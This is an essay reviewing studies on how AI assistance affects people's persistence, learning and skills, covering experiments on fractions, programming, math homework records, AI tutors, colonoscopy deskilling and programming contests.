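Russell's argument is also about whether people keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. They gave some participants an AI assistant, then removed it without warning before the last three problems, which anyone could skip without penalty. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had never had it.

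Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers chose whom to count. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but not those who had got their answers from the AI. In the second experiment they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The result was clearer in the third experiment, on reading comprehension, where the AI group solved 76% against the unaided group's 89%, and skipped 8% against 1%.

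In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the unaided group. But people chose how to use the assistant. Those who had access to it but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the unaided group, so they probably started out better at fractions in a way the short pretest didn't detect.

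Each online session took about fifteen minutes, and pay didn't depend on correct answers. The fact that participants gave up on fraction problems is therefore weak evidence about whether people would give up on learning medicine or engineering.

Adults with more at stake also learned less with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. On average, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17%.

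The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant. The widest gap was in debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

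| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
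| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the average without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. These groups are very small, and people again sorted themselves into them. Still, the first and fourth rows are interesting to compare because both groups let the AI write the code and differed mainly in whether they then tried to understand it.

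### Three years of math homework

All these tests took place within minutes or hours of using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online math program. McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS, employs four of the five authors. The study compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen.

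After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, college students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems. The drop reached 27% after eleven quarters. It was 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders (about age ten).

The students also seem to have retained less. On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 60% right, they would now get about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were asking AI for the answers.

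Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't tell which students used AI, and their records of study time and placement tests cover different groups of students. The 25% figure is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 2% to 44%. They argue that only AI use would move scores on supervised and unsupervised tests in opposite directions. This difference in scores is good evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but supervised scores could have fallen for another reason, such as weaker reading, which would make word problems harder. Even so, the pattern fits what the experiments found, and no researcher had told these students to use AI.

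### Where AI tutors helped

At Harvard, the physics lecturers Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested an AI tutor they had designed on 194 students in Kestin's course. Each student took one lesson with the tutor and another in a class where students worked in groups with an instructor. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports that the students learned significantly more from the tutor, and in less time. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that they learned perhaps twice as much. The class was a demanding comparison because the lecturers had planned it on the same teaching principles as the tutor. But the trial covered only two lessons, and the people who ran it had also built the tutor.

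*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), evaluated a longer trial in Nigeria, a six-week after-school program in which secondary students practiced English with Microsoft Copilot. Participants finished 0.31 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group, which would put the average participant above about 62% of that group. The program also gave them extra time on English, so the chatbot may account for only part of the gain.

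An older trial doesn't fit a simple distinction between AI that gives answers and AI that gives hints. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) gave beginners a tool that wrote code for them. While they had it, their code was correct 1.8 times as often as that of beginners without it. After losing it, they did about as well as the others, including a week later. The tool may have done them no harm because, after each task they wrote with it, they had to modify code by hand, which required understanding what the tool had written.

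Researchers in Taipei gave high-school students in a five-month programming course the same AI tutor but varied their practice problems. Half received problems that a program picked to suit their level, and half worked through a fixed sequence. The students with tailored problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam without AI. The Hechinger Report noted that the students were volunteers and that only those new to the programming language gained. Since every student had the tutor, the trial didn't test whether the tutor itself helped.

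### Who does the thinking

In most of these studies, people learned less when the AI gave them answers, but not when they still had to work out the problem. The difference came more from how people used the AI than from the technology. Both chatbots in the Turkish trial and Copilot in Nigeria ran on the same model, GPT-4.

The effect also depends on what the AI replaced. At Harvard it replaced a class, while in Nigeria it was used in addition to school. The Turkish pupils already had a teacher, and the ordinary chatbot replaced their own practice. So an AI tutor may help a lot where teaching is scarce or poor, and much less where pupils already have good lessons and mainly need to practice.

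The hint-giving chatbot is a small, working example of the machine Russell describes, which could tie the child's shoelaces but is designed not to. It also has the limits he expects. The Turkish pupils couldn't switch to a chatbot that would give them the answers, because a teacher and another member of staff were in the room to stop them opening other websites. Outside a trial, pupils can usually open an ordinary chatbot instead.

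In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants in the group that wasn't supposed to use AI used it anyway. After clearer warnings, about 25% still did. The participants were paid, and many presumably just wanted to finish quickly, so the figures may not hold for people who want to learn. But they suggest that some people will leave a tool that makes them do the work for one that doesn't, which is how Russell expects dependence to grow.

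### Doctors and colonoscopies

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had, after a tool takes over the work. The best-known evidence of deskilling with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such software. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. It warns that patients weren't assigned at random, so the drop might partly reflect a different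 mix of patients or the time of year.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted growths of at least five millimeters, which are easier to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% afterwards, not a significant change. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. After they stopped using it, their rate was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

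The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured how they did without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. If that explains the Polish drop, the doctors had fallen into the habit of searching less but hadn't forgotten how to search. However, the Norwegian trial is small, and three of its less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

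This is mildly good news about reversing a loss of skill, but only for people who learned the skill before AI arrived. Russell is more concerned about people who never learn it. The closest evidence on them is *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which compared the later work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better than those who hadn't. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, but the result makes sense, because software that marks a spot shows a trainee where to look and leaves the trainee to examine it.

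### Chess, Go and programming contests

People still study chess and Go, although a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and another beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. This is weak evidence against Russell's concern that people will lose the incentive to learn when machines can do the work. People play these games for pleasure, and serious tournaments forbid help from computers, so a player who wants to win still has to learn.

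Programming contests are a more useful case, because programming is also a job. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, unless they had also taken part in one of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the collegiate contest, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice even tended to do better without AI.

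The paper's explanation is that elite contests select people for their own skill, so they let in those who use AI to practice more and keep out those who use it to avoid practicing. The study infers AI use from patterns in people's practice, so it can't show that AI slowed anyone down. But if the explanation is right, a few people may keep improving while most learn less. A society could probably live with that in programming contests. In sanitation or medicine, it would depend on how many experts each field needs and whether anyone still tests people working without AI.

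### From months to generations

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. It points out that experiments can measure whether people gain skills, but only in small groups, while records of how millions of people use AI don't show what those people learn. The ALEKS study partly closes that gap, but only for one subject and without data on the AI use itself.

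Nearly everyone in these studies also had some reason to learn. The Turkish pupils' practice and exam scores counted towards their grades, the American students needed to place into a college course, and the doctors had patients to examine. Russell's warning is about people who no longer have such reasons. The studies may be too optimistic a guide to how those people would behave, since many participants let AI do the work even when they had reason to learn.

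These studies could also overstate the harm to learning. Each measured one skill, and none measured what people did with the time they saved. A student who hurries through word problems might spend the extra hour learning something else. Schools have also had only a few years to adapt, and could move more practice into the classroom or set more problems that a chatbot can't easily solve.

Transmission is even harder to study because it takes at least two generations, one to learn a skill and another to learn it from the first. None of these studies followed its learners long enough to see whether they could teach anyone else.
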